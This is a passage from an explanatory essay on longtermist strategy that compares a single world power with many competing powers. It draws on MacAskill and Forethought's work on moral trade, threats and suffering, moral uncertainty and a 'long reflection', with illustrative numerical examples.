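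They model the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. Five factors of 0.9 give a future worth 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.1, the future is worth less than 0.07, although the average of the factors is still 0.74. If all five vary independently and every value is equally likely, the expected value is about 0.03, and three in four futures are worth less than 0.034.

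*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures worse than nothing, which would be easy to produce. The objection is serious because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a negative product. The factors may not be independent either, because a society that thinks carefully about the treatment of digital minds will probably think carefully about wellbeing too.

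A narrow target lowers the singleton's score in the original example. If a well-meaning ruler typically achieved only a tenth of what was possible, the score would fall from 0.30 to 0.03 on the proportional scale. The multipolar world's score would fall just as far if its good powers all made similar mistakes, but they would probably make different ones.

How much effort should go into survival also depends on how wide a range of futures one counts as close to ideal. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 10% of what it could. If those figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future ideal would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. But for someone who values a typical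 surviving future at 80% of the best, either change would add 16%.

### Could compromise reach it?

If everyone who thought long enough reached the correct moral view and acted on it, the number of powers would hardly matter, because even a dictator would do so. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) believed something like this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote it, are doubtful. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones, even with superintelligent advisers. Wealth alone is unlikely to make people generous. They estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away about $50 billion.

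They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as many good lives as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and trade the other galaxies to the minority for something the majority wanted closer to home, and both groups would get almost everything they cared about.

In the original example, this could raise the share of resources going to good ends from a tenth to nearly all, and the multipolar world's proportional score from 0.09 to nearly 0.90. The multipolar world would overtake the singleton once that share passed a third. A person who values resources proportionally could therefore prefer many powers after all, provided most of the others were easily satisfied.

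Some people might want more galaxies for their own sake, or more shrines to themselves than their rivals have. Two groups that both want every galaxy have little to trade, unless one use of a galaxy can satisfy both, as a society of blissful and wise people might. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing in proportion to their resources as among people in general. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of that group. With equal bargaining power, they would get about a tenth of the distant galaxies even if they agreed among themselves, and the multipolar world would score only about 0.09 after trade.

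Many owners might also neglect things they all wanted. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who care a little about moral causes and more about their own pleasures. Suppose each of a thousand owners gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending a given sum on herself, and 0.01 whenever any of them spends that sum on ending poverty. Acting alone, each would spend the sum on herself. If all thousand switched, each would get 10 units instead of 1. They could arrange this through a pledge that binds each of them only if the others join, and a democratic singleton could do it through taxes.

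A singleton run by a few people may not represent the right values at all. If one person in a million holds the correct view, a dictator chosen at random has a one-in-a-million chance of holding it. Among a hundred million people with some power, about a hundred would hold it, and they could bargain. Arguments like these raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%.

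### Suffering, threats and a cruel ruler

Bargaining can also make the future much worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torture many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he loses the means to do good, and other people learn that threats work on him.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that prioritizes preventing suffering, has studied how conflict between AIs could cause it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI an extra goal unrelated to suffering, such as preventing anyone from making a metal sphere of an exact size. If the AI gives this goal as much weight as preventing torture, someone trying to extort resources from it can threaten to make the sphere instead, and carrying out the threat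 would produce a sphere rather than torture. This works only if the AI really has the new goal and the people making threats believe that it does.

A singleton has nobody to bargain with, except perhaps distant aliens, so most threats of this kind would disappear. But the singleton itself might be cruel. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is, and that it would then devote all its resources to causing suffering. Suppose also that a surviving multipolar world spends 1% of its resources on carrying out threats. The expected share of resources spent on causing suffering is then 1% under the singleton and 0.9% under many powers. A person who cared only about suffering would slightly prefer many powers, but would prefer the singleton if threats took 2%.

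That person would also divide the singleton's 70% chance of being bad according to how much suffering each bad outcome would involve. A ruler that replaced everyone with unfeeling machines would be a disaster by almost any other standard, but it would cause no further suffering. Some people with this view might prefer an empty universe to a flourishing one with a small amount of torture in it.

Many people care about both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight. In draft work, MacAskill puts that weight at roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness. With a weight of ten and the same 1% figures, the proportional scores are 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10) for the singleton and zero (0.09 − 0.09) for the multipolar world. Halving the resources spent on threats would raise the multipolar world's score by about 0.045, half the value of all the good it achieved before trade.

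Nobody has good estimates of either danger. Forethought's essay says its authors have not studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little on the subject because describing threats might encourage people to make them. MacAskill adds that many people who work on preventing extreme suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do it. An advantage as small as the one in this example should therefore not determine the choice.

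### Acting without knowing which view is right

People who are unsure which scale is correct might average the scores, weighted by their confidence in each scale. If they are equally confident in both, the singleton scores 0.30 and the multipolar world about 0.50. The singleton scores higher only if they are more than 74% confident in the proportional scale.

That average assumes the best feasible future matters equally on both scales. Someone might think far more is at stake if the proportional view is true. If the best future mattered three times as much on that view, the singleton would be the better choice even if the two views were equally likely.

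Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this choice can matter by comparing a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of leading to a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-ideal future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the near-ideal future scores 1 and the dystopia is the worst feasible, then on their illustrative figures the two options score as follows.

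| View | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Both good and bad have limits | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Good has a limit, bad has none | 0.77 | About −999 |
| Simple average | 0.53 | About −333 |

The simple average strongly favours caution because, on the third view, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. If people adjust the scales so that each view's scores vary equally over a typical range of futures, caution comes out only slightly ahead. If they instead match the views in pairs, according to what each pair agrees about, the ambitious option comes out far ahead.

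Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the simple average because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Anyone who had set the value of the best feasible future at 1 would then have had to give each additional planet, on the proportional view, less than a billionth of its previous importance. It would be absurd for that view to lose influence because there was more to gain. They tentatively conclude that the proportional view should have more influence than a simple average gives it, at least when every option is better than extinction. This strengthens the case for a singleton, but their own example shows that a small chance of an enormous evil can reverse the result.

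### Time to think

Since so much depends on questions nobody can yet answer, it might be best to avoid settling them now. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what a flourishing society would be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats this as one version of a broader aim, a society on course for a nearly ideal future without knowing what that future is. Such a society would have low risks, ways to settle disputes and many open options. The reason for not aiming at a particular utopia, given in Wiblin's 2026 interview with MacAskill, is that locking in today's best guesses would also lock in errors nobody has noticed.

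Humanity would lose very little of the reachable universe by waiting, provided nobody set off early. People alive now would lose far more if they had to wait for medicine, but a society could cure diseases immediately and postpone only decisions that later generations couldn't reverse.

The larger drawback of waiting is the risk of disaster in the meantime. Suppose humanity would reach a future worth 0.1 if it chose now and 0.5 if it reflected for 10,000 years. Reflecting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk of losing everything is below about one in 6,200. For someone with a satiable view, who scores the two futures at 0.8 and 0.9, the risk must be below one in 85,000. People who are easily satisfied therefore have less reason to wait, as well as less reason to gamble.

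A single ruler could keep the peace during a reflection but might also decide which conclusions people were allowed to reach. More points of view would survive under many powers, but those powers might race for territory before anyone had finished thinking. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests a compromise for the case where the first project to build human-level AI becomes a world government in practice. A coalition of democracies would run the project under a temporary agreement, like the one that founded the satellite consortium Intelsat in 1964, and negotiate a permanent one after a fixed number of years. Fixed voting shares would prevent countries from gaining power by creating millions of digital citizens.

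The coalition would leave out most of humanity, and the note defends this partly by counting people. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including everyone else multiplies it by only 80. But people in the same few countries share schools, news and religions, so the excluded billions may hold many views that the included citizens don't. The note also says that outsiders would need large benefits and credible promises that the coalition would respect their sovereignty, since they might otherwise attack the project. The note is unfinished and doesn't claim that such a coalition would be best all things considered.

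A long delay seems to need an enforcer, because any one power could end it for everybody by sending out ships. Suppose ten powers agree to wait, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of breaking the agreement. They would have a 90% chance of keeping it for a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of keeping it for 10,000 years. An authority that could stop every launch for that long, and that nobody could overthrow, would be close to a singleton, so its founders would already have chosen one of the futures.

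The objection is much weaker if the reflection is short. Forethought's essay suggests that AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. A few decades might then be enough, and treaties with inspectors at the launch sites might last that long. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and institutions still made decisions at their usual speed. If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Any agreement could therefore be hardest to keep in the first years after superintelligence, even though people would need it only briefly.

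A temporary enforcer must also give up its power on time. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months in an emergency, and for centuries they stepped down. But in 44 BC the Senate made Julius Caesar dictator for life. A hidden overlord could prevent early launches without asking anyone for such powers, but the people debating what to do with the stars wouldn't control them.
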